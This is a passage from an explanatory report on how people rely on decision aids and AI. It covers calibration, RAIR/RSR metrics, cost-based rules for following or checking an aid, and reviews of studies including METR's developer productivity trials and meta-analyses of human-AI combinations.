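An aid improves an operator's work when she follows its correct diagnoses and rejects its wrong ones, but she has to choose before she knows which are correct. Knowing the aid's overall accuracy is less useful for this choice than it seems.

### Calibration and appropriate reliance

An operator's trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. For example, she expects her fault-finding aid to be right 70 per cent of the time, and it is. Lee and Moray used "calibration" in this sense in 1994. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bauhs and Cooke, also in 1994, defined calibration as the relation between a system's reliability and how much people rely on it.

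Appropriate reliance concerns individual decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports a common definition, under which people rely appropriately on an AI when they agree with its correct recommendations and disagree with its incorrect ones. Well-calibrated confidence in a system does not guarantee appropriate reliance. Bauhs and Cooke found that giving people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice, helped calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

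Even an operator who acts on a correct estimate can do badly. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, take the case of an AI that is right in seven out of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it in seven out of ten. If she follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the other three, she gets all ten decisions right. If she overrides three correct recommendations and follows all three wrong ones, she gets only four right. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, her expected accuracy is:

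0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The first term is the correct advice she follows, and the second is the wrong advice she overrides. If she had followed the AI in every case, she would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Her accuracy is 12 percentage points lower because she follows it in only 70 per cent of cases, even though matching her reliance to the AI's accuracy looks like good calibration.

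Whether an operator should judge an aid's advice case by case depends on the kind of errors the aid makes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could notice, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, she should always follow an aid that is better than she is on average and never follow one that is worse. Judging each case can only help if some errors are systematic, for example if the aid tends to fail during start-up. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between such levels of capability.

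A very accurate aid also leaves little room for improvement. Schoeffer and colleagues show that to beat an aid that is 70 per cent accurate at yes-or-no decisions, a person must follow more than 40 per cent of its recommendations. To beat one that is 90 per cent accurate, she must follow more than 80 per cent, because otherwise she will override too many correct recommendations.

Changing an operator's general level of trust is a crude way to correct their reliance on automation. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that people with less trust are less likely to accept wrong advice but also rely less overall. To reject only the wrong advice, an operator must be able to identify reasons not to rely on the aid in a particular case.

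### When to follow the aid

Suppose the operator has her own diagnosis and the aid displays a different one. Given everything she can see, the aid's diagnosis has a probability p of being right and hers has a probability q. Acting on the aid's diagnosis costs a if it is wrong, and acting on her own costs h if it is wrong. She should follow the aid when:

(1 − p) × a < (1 − q) × h

If both mistakes are equally bad, she should follow whichever diagnosis is more likely to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a more general form of this comparison in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, where an ideal decision-maker picks the recommendation with the higher expected payoff.

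An aid may indicate a failed sensor when the operator suspects a leak. One of the two is certainly the cause, and the aid is 80 per cent likely to be right. Ignoring a real leak would lose ten hours of production, while searching for a nonexistent leak would lose one. The expected loss is 2 hours (0.2 × 10) from following the aid and 0.8 hours (0.8 × 1) from searching. The operator should therefore search for the leak, even though the aid is probably right.

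Four times out of five, the operator will find no leak. On the common definition of appropriate reliance, she will then have relied too little on the automation, because she rejected a correct diagnosis. But her decision was good each time, given what she knew. An evaluator who judges her only by how each case turned out could train her to ignore leaks.

### When to check

The operator can often check a diagnosis before acting on it. Guo and colleagues do not include the cost of checking, so the following rule is this reference's own. It applies when she would otherwise follow the aid. She should check when:

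e × d × g − (1 − e) × f × m > c

Here e is the probability that the diagnosis is wrong, d is the share of wrong diagnoses that the check catches, and g is the benefit of catching one. The share of correct diagnoses that the check makes her reject is f, and m is the loss from each such mistake. The burden of the check itself is c, including the attention it takes from the rest of the plant.

Suppose the aid is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The check catches 80 per cent of its errors, saving an hour each time, but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct diagnoses, wasting 20 minutes each time. Before counting the time it takes, the check saves an average of 4.8 − 0.9, or 3.9 minutes per diagnosis. The operator should make the check only if it takes less time than that.

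If engineers improve the aid so that it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the same check does slightly more harm than good, even if it takes no time, because it rejects too many correct diagnoses. But if an undetected error wastes 60 hours instead of one, the check is worth nearly an hour of her time, even with the better aid.

A check that cannot catch the aid's errors, such as the hourly GPS plot on the *Royal Majesty*, is useless however carefully the operator makes it.

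People seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that they are less likely to over-rely on an AI when a correct answer matters a lot, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet. Some over-reliance may therefore be sensible because it saves effort. An operator who accepts a diagnosis without checking it has not necessarily made a bad decision, even if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

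### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Counting how often people end up with the right answer doesn't show whether the aid helped them. An operator who correctly diagnoses a leak may have ignored the aid, even if it gave the same diagnosis. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer alone first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. They calculate two ratios, using only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

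Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer:

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected by following the AI ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep a correct first answer despite wrong advice:

RSR = correct first answers kept ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

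RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who never does has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Scoring 1 on both is unlikely in practice because nobody can detect random errors.

The ratios are now common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies, of which ten use RAIR and nine use RSR. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may stick to their first answer, and that many real jobs do not involve an independent first answer. For example, an operator who sees the aid's diagnosis as soon as the alarm sounds has no such answer to record.

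The ratios also leave out cases where both the person and the AI were wrong at first. If an operator rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis, drops her own wrong idea and finds the real fault, neither ratio changes. Cabitza and others propose a "dominance" approach that counts such cases and classifies the technology's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Only two of the 22 studies use it.

### A hundred faults

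An aid can increase accuracy and still make the work worse. In an invented example, an operator diagnoses 100 pressure alarms, each caused by either a leak or a failed sensor. She and the aid are both right in 56 cases, only the aid is right in 24, only the operator is right in 14, and neither is right in 6. The operator alone would get 70 right, and the aid alone would get 80.

With the aid's first display, the operator follows the aid in 12 of the 24 cases where only it is right, and keeps her own answer in 7 of the 14 where only she is right. Together with the 56 cases where both are right, this raises her accuracy to 75 per cent. After engineers make the display more persuasive, she follows the aid in 20 of the 24 cases but keeps her own answer in only 3 of the 14, and her accuracy rises to 79 per cent.

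The 14 cases where only she is right are all leaks that the aid misclassifies as failed sensors. Missing a leak loses three hours of production. Every other error is a needless search for a leak, which loses one hour.

| | Operator alone | First display | Second display | Aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| RAIR | – | 50% | 83% | – |
| RSR | – | 50% | 21% | – |
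| Missed leaks (3 hours each) | 0 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Needless searches (1 hour each) | 30 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Total cost in hours | 30 | 39 | 43 | 48 |

The ranking by time lost is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. Compared with the operator working alone, the aid loses 9 hours with the first display and 13 with the second, not counting any time she spends reading the display.

The operator gained accuracy almost entirely by following the aid more often. With the first display, she followed it in half of the cases where only it was right and half of those where only she was right, so she could have done as well by tossing a coin. With the second display, the figures were 83 and 79 per cent, so she was hardly better at telling when to follow it. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a design change can increase accuracy simply by making people accept more recommendations. In *When Modalities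 (Dis)Agree*, for instance, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, without evidence that participants had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

Two designs can produce the same accuracy even if one makes people follow the aid less and the other makes them follow it more. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an aid is correct 70 per cent of the time, and people follow half of its recommendations without being able to tell which are correct, so half of their decisions are right. One design makes them follow only 30 per cent of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another makes them follow 90 per cent and wrongly override the other 10 per cent. Accuracy rises to 60 per cent with either design.

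Under the rule for following the aid, the operator should have ignored it here. Whenever she and the aid disagree, she suspects a leak and the aid indicates a failed sensor. The aid is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63 per cent. But following it loses an average of 1.1 hours, while searching for a leak loses 0.63, so she should always search unless she can tell when the aid is right.

She could also check whenever she and the aid disagree. If a ten-minute test could always identify a leak, testing all 38 cases would take about 6.3 hours, and the only other loss would be the 6 hours from cases where neither she nor the aid was right. She would lose about 12 hours in total, compared with 30 if she worked alone. Not all of that saving would come from the aid, however, because she could run the same test without it, and a fair baseline would account for that.

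### Relying too much, too little or in the wrong cases

Counting an operator's errors can lead engineers to contradictory conclusions about what to fix. With the second display, the operator was slightly less accurate than the aid alone, which suggests that she should have followed it more often. But when she and the aid disagreed, 11 of her 15 errors came from following it, which suggests that she should have followed it less often. Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published research and propose to resolve it by separating two sources of loss.

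They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. They then compare what she actually achieved with two ideals. The benchmark is the best expected result she could get by choosing between her own answer and the AI's in each case, using all the information available to her. The "mis-reliant rational benchmark" is the best result she could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as she really did, but could choose the cases. The two losses are:

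Reliance loss = benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark

Discrimination loss = mis-reliant benchmark − actual result

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most a person could gain from choosing case by case. That maximum gain is the gap between the benchmark and a baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer.

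Suppose that, in the example, a second gauge on the operator's screen would have shown her which faults were leaks if she had read it properly. She would then have settled all 38 disagreements correctly by following the aid in 24 of them, so the benchmark would be 6 hours lost. The baseline would be the 30 hours she would lose working alone.

With the first display, she followed the aid in only 19 disagreements. If those had been the best 19, she would have made five needless searches and lost 11 hours in all. Her reliance loss was therefore 5 hours. She actually lost 39 hours, so her discrimination loss was 28 hours.

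With the second display, she followed the aid 31 times, and at least seven of those had to be missed leaks. Following it that often meant losing at least 27 hours, which makes her reliance loss 21 hours and her discrimination loss 16. The more persuasive display made over-reliance her main problem. Engineers could improve the first display by drawing her attention to the gauge, but with the second they would also need to stop her from following the aid so often.

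The results depend heavily on what information the operator had, so evaluators have to establish what she could have noticed. Without the second gauge or any other clue, the best policy would have been to search for a leak in every disagreement and lose 30 hours. All 9 of the extra hours she lost with the first display would then be reliance loss, and the same behaviour would count as relying on the aid too much rather than too little.

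Guo and colleagues deal with this by estimating upper and lower limits for the benchmark. For the upper limit, they treat every case as unique, which in effect assumes that an ideal person could know each answer. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and assume only that this person knows which answer tends to be right in each group.

They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI. The participants followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance little compared with following it on the wrong questions. Explanations that help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail may therefore be more useful than ones that adjust their overall trust. The method can also reveal a poor experiment. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so consistently better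 than the participants that even an ideal person would have gained little by combining its judgments with theirs.

The method's benchmark allows only a choice between two existing answers, so an operator who finds a third explanation for a fault could do better than the supposed ideal.

### Who sets the costs

Whether the aid's support is positive or negative depends on the judgment that a missed leak is three times as bad as a needless search. If every error had counted as one lost hour, support would have been +5 hours with the first display and +9 with the second. Both displays help if a missed leak is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless search, and both do harm if it is more than about 1.8 times as bad. Evaluators can report these break-even points so that people who disagree about how bad each error is can see whether their disagreement changes the conclusion.

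In experiments, researchers usually determine how much each error matters by how they pay participants. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer, which made every error equally bad. In a hypothetical experiment by Guo and colleagues, participants predict whether defendants will be arrested again and earn 50 cents for each correct prediction. This payment also treats the two possible errors as equally serious, but a defendant would be unlikely to agree that they are.

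RAIR and RSR do not account for how harmful an error is either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses both ratios for a task in which lay people chose between a cold, influenza and dengue. Mistaking dengue for a cold is usually much more dangerous than the reverse, but the ratios count both errors equally.

A plant operator's losses from an error may differ from her employer's. Suppose she expects her manager to excuse an error she makes by following the aid, but to blame her for one she makes by overriding it. If the blame makes an error from overriding feel twice as bad, her expected loss is about 1.3 hours if she searches for a leak and 1.1 if she follows the aid. She will follow it, although the plant loses more that way. More training in how the aid works would not change her decision, but a different policy on blame might.

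The people who would suffer most from a leak may live near the plant and have no say in either calculation. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that legal and ethical requirements, as well as performance, could determine what levels of RAIR and RSR count as appropriate. In their own experiment, they count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together perform better than either would alone. Neither display in the example passes this test, because the aid alone gets 80 cases right. The test is stricter than asking whether the aid helps the operator, since an aid can greatly improve her work and still be more accurate without her.

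### Lost skill, rare failures and shared errors

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that researchers rarely measure whether people lose their skills by relying on AI, and mostly study one-off interactions. RAIR and RSR can stay the same while an operator's skill declines. Suppose the operator in the example used to be right in 14 cases where the aid was wrong, and after a few years is right in only 6 of them. If she still keeps half of her correct answers when the aid is wrong, and accepts half of the aid's correct answers when she is wrong, both ratios stay at 50 per cent. Her accuracy with the first display falls from 75 to 71 per cent, but her accuracy without the aid falls from 70 to 62 per cent, so the aid's apparent benefit grows from 5 percentage points to 9.

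A hundred cases are also too few to judge rare failures. If a kind of failure has not occurred in 100 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A failure that happens once in 1,000 cases and loses 1,000 hours adds an average of 100 hours to every 100 cases, far more than the difference between the two displays. Engineers have to estimate such risks from how the aid works and from failures elsewhere, because they cannot wait for enough accidents.

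Laboratory studies often make errors common so that there are enough to analyse. The AI that Schemmer and colleagues used was 86 per cent accurate, but they chose the test cases so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants whose first answer was right rejected wrong advice about 70 per cent of the time. People who see an error only once a month may be much worse at catching it, since operators with other work to do tend to miss the failures of highly reliable automation.

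Errors that the operator and the aid share are also hard to detect. In the six cases where both were wrong, they agreed, so she had no reason to check. Neither RAIR nor RSR includes these cases.

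## Experiments that measure both confidence and task results

To find out whether people's confidence in an aid matches the help they get from it, researchers have to measure confidence, task results with the aid, and task results without it in the same experiment. Few experiments do all three. The study of Army aviators, for instance, had no condition without the automation. In the experiments that come closest, confidence and results matched in some comparisons but not in others.

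### Judging the fat on a plate

In 2020, many researchers tested explainable AI, which gives reasons for its recommendations, by asking people how much they trusted it. Others used a proxy task, in which people predicted the AI's decision instead of making the decision themselves. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that both methods led researchers to choose the wrong explanations.

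Participants looked at 24 photographs of food, each with a question about whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75 per cent of the plates, and its answers came with either inductive or deductive explanations. Inductive explanations showed four photographs of similar plates, and participants had to draw their own conclusions from them. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

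In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They trusted the AI slightly more with the photographs (3.55 out of 5) than with the lists (3.40), and predicted equally well with both. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the food themselves and trusted the lists more. A design team that relied on the proxy task would have chosen the photographs, which people trusted less when they had to make a decision.

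The second experiment also included people who had no AI and people who had its answers without explanations:

| | Trust (1 to 5) | Correct, all plates | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 46% | – | – |
| AI, no explanation | 3.17 | 68% | – | – |
| AI with photographs | 3.44 | 74% (both kinds together) | 78% | 63% |
| AI with ingredient lists | 3.68 | 74% (both kinds together) | 81% | 48% |

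Explanations raised both trust and accuracy, so designers who relied on trust ratings would have been right to include them. But if the aim was to catch the AI's errors, those designers would have chosen the wrong type of explanation, because people trusted the lists more but caught far fewer errors with them.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that subjective measures did not predict performance, a broader claim than their results support. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. If the averages in the table are taken at face value, people shown the photographs were 15 percentage points more accurate on the quarter of plates where the AI was wrong and 3 points less accurate on the rest, for a net gain of about 1.5 points. If the AI had been wrong less than one time in six, and people had reacted to its errors in the same way, the more trusted explanations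 would have led to higher overall accuracy.

People also had little to contribute to the task. Working alone, they did no better than chance, so almost any competent advice would have helped. With explanations they scored 74 per cent, while accepting every recommendation would have given them 75. The results may not apply to an operator who can already trace most faults herself. The team did get the same pattern of main results when it repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up.

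In a third study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made the participants examine the explanations more carefully. If so, thinking aloud, the usual method for finding out why people trust a system, can change how much they trust it.

### Chat and dashboards for drone alerts

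An intrusion detector checks a drone's network traffic and flight data for signs of a cyberattack. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review 20 of a detector's past alerts. The detector was right about 14 of them. One group saw only its verdicts. A second also had a dashboard of charts showing what had led to each verdict and what would have changed it. A third could get the same evidence by questioning a language model.

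The researchers recorded each person's decision before and after using the interface. They used these decisions to calculate RAIR (how often people switched to good advice) and RSR (how often they resisted bad advice).

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | – | 4.20 | 4.23 |
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| RSR | 57% | 29% | 11% |
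| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

People trusted the conversational interface and the dashboard almost equally, and found the conversation slightly more useful (4.10 against 3.90). But the trust ratings did not predict how often people kept a correct first answer when the detector was wrong. Those who used the conversation kept only 11 per cent of their correct first answers, compared with 29 per cent for those who used the dashboard.

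If each decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict, the averages also suggest where the gain in accuracy came from. People accepted about 93 per cent of correct verdicts with either interface, compared with 76 per cent when they saw the verdict alone. They accepted 70 per cent of wrong verdicts with the dashboard, no more than with the verdict alone, and 80 per cent with the conversation. On that assumption, the dashboard helped people accept correct verdicts without making them more likely to accept wrong ones. Its low RSR makes it look more harmful than that, perhaps because RSR leaves out people who at first agreed with a wrong verdict and then used the charts to reject it.

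Nguyen and colleagues argue that fluent answers made the detector's advice too easy to accept. This is plausible, but they tested only whether the three groups differed overall and did not test the conversation against the dashboard. With 19 people in each group, the gap in RSR between those two interfaces is about one and a half times its standard error, and the gap in accuracy is smaller still. There is much better evidence that people gave up more correct answers with the conversation than with the verdict alone. Some of the reported test statistics also look too large for 57 people. In a rough recalculation from the published averages and spreads, the overall differences in RSR and accuracy remain significant, but the difference in RAIR does not.

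The artificial setting affected the size of these results. The researchers picked the alerts so that 30 per cent of the detector's verdicts were wrong, and made its stated confidence a poor guide to whether it was right. The language model, Llama 3.1, was old by August 2026. Every group saw the detector's verdicts, so the final scores do not show how well people would have done without them.

In the drone study, people treated errors differently without reporting different trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* describes an experiment in which trust did differ. Some participants corrected an object detector by adjusting the boxes it had drawn around things in photographs, while others only marked its answers right or wrong. Those who adjusted the boxes trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate. Believing that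 it was learning from their corrections made no significant difference. All the participants thought the detector was getting worse, although its accuracy was constant.

The same team then had people adjust lists of the words that best identified a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. These corrections did not lower trust, and participants thought the system was improving, although its accuracy again stayed the same. Plant operators who are asked to correct an aid's factual mistakes may therefore come to trust it less even if its performance has not declined.

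### Developers who believed AI had saved them time

People's beliefs about how much time a tool saves are easier to check than their trust in it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, checked such beliefs with 16 software developers between February and June 2025. They reported the study in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

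The developers had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from these projects and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The tasks took about two hours on average. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

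Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI as:

Change in time = E[time with AI allowed] ÷ E[time without] − 1

This measure compares the same two situations as task support does, but it counts only time, and a positive figure means that the work took longer with AI. The comparison is fair because developers who were allowed to use AI could choose not to, as they could at work. They also defined the tasks before the coin toss, so nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

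Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and 54 machine learning specialists a saving of 38 per cent.

The developers were otherwise fairly good judges of their work. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. The main result also relied on the times they reported for each task, with screen recordings as a check. But their overall judgment of the AI's effect contradicted those reported times. Researchers who have to rely on self-reports may therefore do better to ask for a time after each task than for an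 impression at the end.

In 74 usable recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted less than 44 per cent of what the AI generated and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown: the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, and the developers' optimism may have led them to use AI on tasks where it slowed them down. This evidence is only suggestive, because the team looked at 21 possible causes in a small sample.

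Some developers found working with AI less effortful, and Becker and colleagues could not determine whether they were accepting slower work because it was easier. If a task takes an hour without AI and 11 minutes longer with it, using AI could still be worthwhile for a developer who would rather spend the extra 11 minutes than the extra effort. The developers' estimates were still wrong, because they were asked to estimate time.

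After many hours of using the AI, the developers estimated how much it had helped with their own work, rather than how much they trusted it. They were wrong about whether it had helped or hindered them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure task support with a questionnaire, because an operator's opinion that an aid saves her time can be wrong even though it is about the task.

The study had only sixteen developers, and METR's confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the true effect may have been close to zero. Even then, the developers' estimate of a 20 per cent time saving would have been far too high. METR (2025) therefore considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the conclusion that AI slows developers down.

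An earlier trial had a very different result. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, with or without GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. According to Becker and colleagues, those with Copilot were 56 per cent faster. The two results are compatible, because a basic, self-contained exercise resembles much of the material that AI models are trained on, and no programmer has years of private knowledge to bring to it.

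### METR's follow-up and the missing baseline

The slowdown is no longer a good description of AI's effect on programmers. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that carry out longer pieces of work on their own. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
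|---|---|---|
| Developers' belief after the first trial | −20% | – |
| Measured in the first trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, ten original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI speeds developers up, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

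The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part for that reason, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which the coin toss ruled out AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

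METR infers that its estimates are probably too low, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones for which people expected the most from AI. This inference assumes AI would have saved the most time where people expected it to, but the first trial gives some reason to doubt their expectations.

An independent blogger's analysis of the new data modestly supports the assumption. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimates that AI cut completion times by about 6 per cent overall. The saving was 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the others. Developers may therefore have had some idea of where AI would help most, even if they could not tell how much. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation and gives no confidence intervals. In a deliberately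 generous calculation that treats half of the potential data as missing, the overall saving rises to about 20 per cent.

Reported gains have grown much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, which would cut completion time by about 67 per cent. The larger of the two cuts in the second experiment, 18 per cent, makes a person only about 1.2 times as fast. The survey covered different people, later tools and other kinds of work, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how wrong anyone was.

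The survey also asked about the value of people's work. The median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI. Speed can rise more than value when AI makes minor jobs quick to do. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive display that would have taken her days without AI. She would never have bothered with it before, because it matters little to her project. Task support depends on the value of the work, so a threefold gain in speed on such jobs would overstate the support AI gives.

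METR has some doubts about even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and in the two cases where METR could inspect the work, it was confident they had overstated the gain. METR (2026) also applied a different method to transcripts from seven of its technical staff, and estimated that their coding agent had cut the time for the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It treats this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

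None of this shows whether developers still misjudge AI as badly as they did in early 2025. A new test would need a baseline of work done without AI, and the users most confident in AI are the least willing to provide one. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back work they want to do with AI, but would remove the realism that made the first trial persuasive.

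### Better than the person, or better than both

Most experiments with AI measure task results but not confidence. They can still show how often AI help improves people's results, and how people working with AI compare with the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

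Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a g of −0.23.

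Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" to mean that a person working with AI does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" to mean that the two together do better than either alone. Augmentation is close to task support because both use the person alone as the baseline, but the experiments mostly scored accuracy or quality and did not account for every drawback of using the AI. Synergy is the right test for a manager who can remove either the person or the machine.

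Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with help from an AI, which was right 73 per cent of the time by itself. The AI made people more accurate, but together they were less accurate than the AI alone. In an experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to follow it.

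The same pattern appeared across the whole collection. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI alone did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the cases, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these figures are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages may not hold for any particular job.

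Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of person and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone, so the shortfall is much less certain than the gain. When the team left out experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank to 0.20 but remained significant. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because effects were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

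The two syntheses differ on explanations: they made no significant difference to performance in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that provided them. Buçinca's results and the drone study both fit the later finding, but Vaccaro and colleagues call their comparisons exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways from those without.

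AI agents did nearly all of the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the figures. A model from a different developer checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of the decisions on full texts, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. The researchers' own checks were equally small, and they accept that different models may make similar mistakes.

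The experiments also had to pass peer review before the agents could include them, so many probably tested models that better ones had already replaced. The size of the gain over people alone should change as models improve. But the shortfall against the better partner has now appeared in two largely separate sets of studies, with two kinds of AI. In the 2024 data it occurred where the AI was already better than the person, so a stronger model will not necessarily remove it.

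## Designing for support as machines gain autonomy

A more accurate machine does not always make its operator much better at her job, so engineers also have to design how the two work together. Their design depends on what they are trying to improve. Suppose they find that the control-room aid is often wrong during plant startup. A warning on the display would make operators warier of the aid, so an engineer trying to raise trust scores has a reason to leave it out, while one trying to support the task would add it if it saved more time on wrong diagnoses than it lost on correct ones that operators then ignored.

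### Who needs what from whom

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw study teams of people and robots. They design for interdependence, meaning the ways team members need or can use each other's help. With four colleagues, they published a method for analysing it in *Coactive Design* (2014).

Designers first break the job into parts and list what each part requires, such as a piece of knowledge or access to a valve. For each part, they judge whether each team member, human or machine, could do it reliably, less than reliably, only with help, or not at all. Next they ask how the other members could help the one doing the part. Some help is essential, and some only makes the work faster or more reliable. Finally, they work out what the members must be able to see, expect and control for that help to be possible.

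Johnson and Bradshaw call these needs observability, predictability and directability. A machine is observable if people can see the relevant facts about its state and the information it has about the task. It is predictable if they can anticipate its actions well enough to plan their own. Their definition of directability, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes, covers both influencing others and being influenced by them. MITRE's *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* uses these three ideas as topics for interviews with experienced staff. It links observability to the big picture, predictability to past and future, and directability to improvising.

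An invented analysis of the control-room aid might look like this:

| Part of the job | The aid alone | What the operator can add | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the drift | Reliable unless a sensor has failed | She may spot a frozen reading | She can see which sensors the aid is using |
| Find the likely cause | Often right | She knows what the maintenance crew did yesterday | She can see the readings behind the diagnosis and tell the aid about the maintenance |
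| Run the confirming checks | Reliable, but may tie up a valve she needs | She can pick a better moment | She knows which check comes next and how long it will take, and can postpone it |
| Choose the repair | Cannot judge the risk to the technician | Her decision is essential | She can see what each repair would interrupt |

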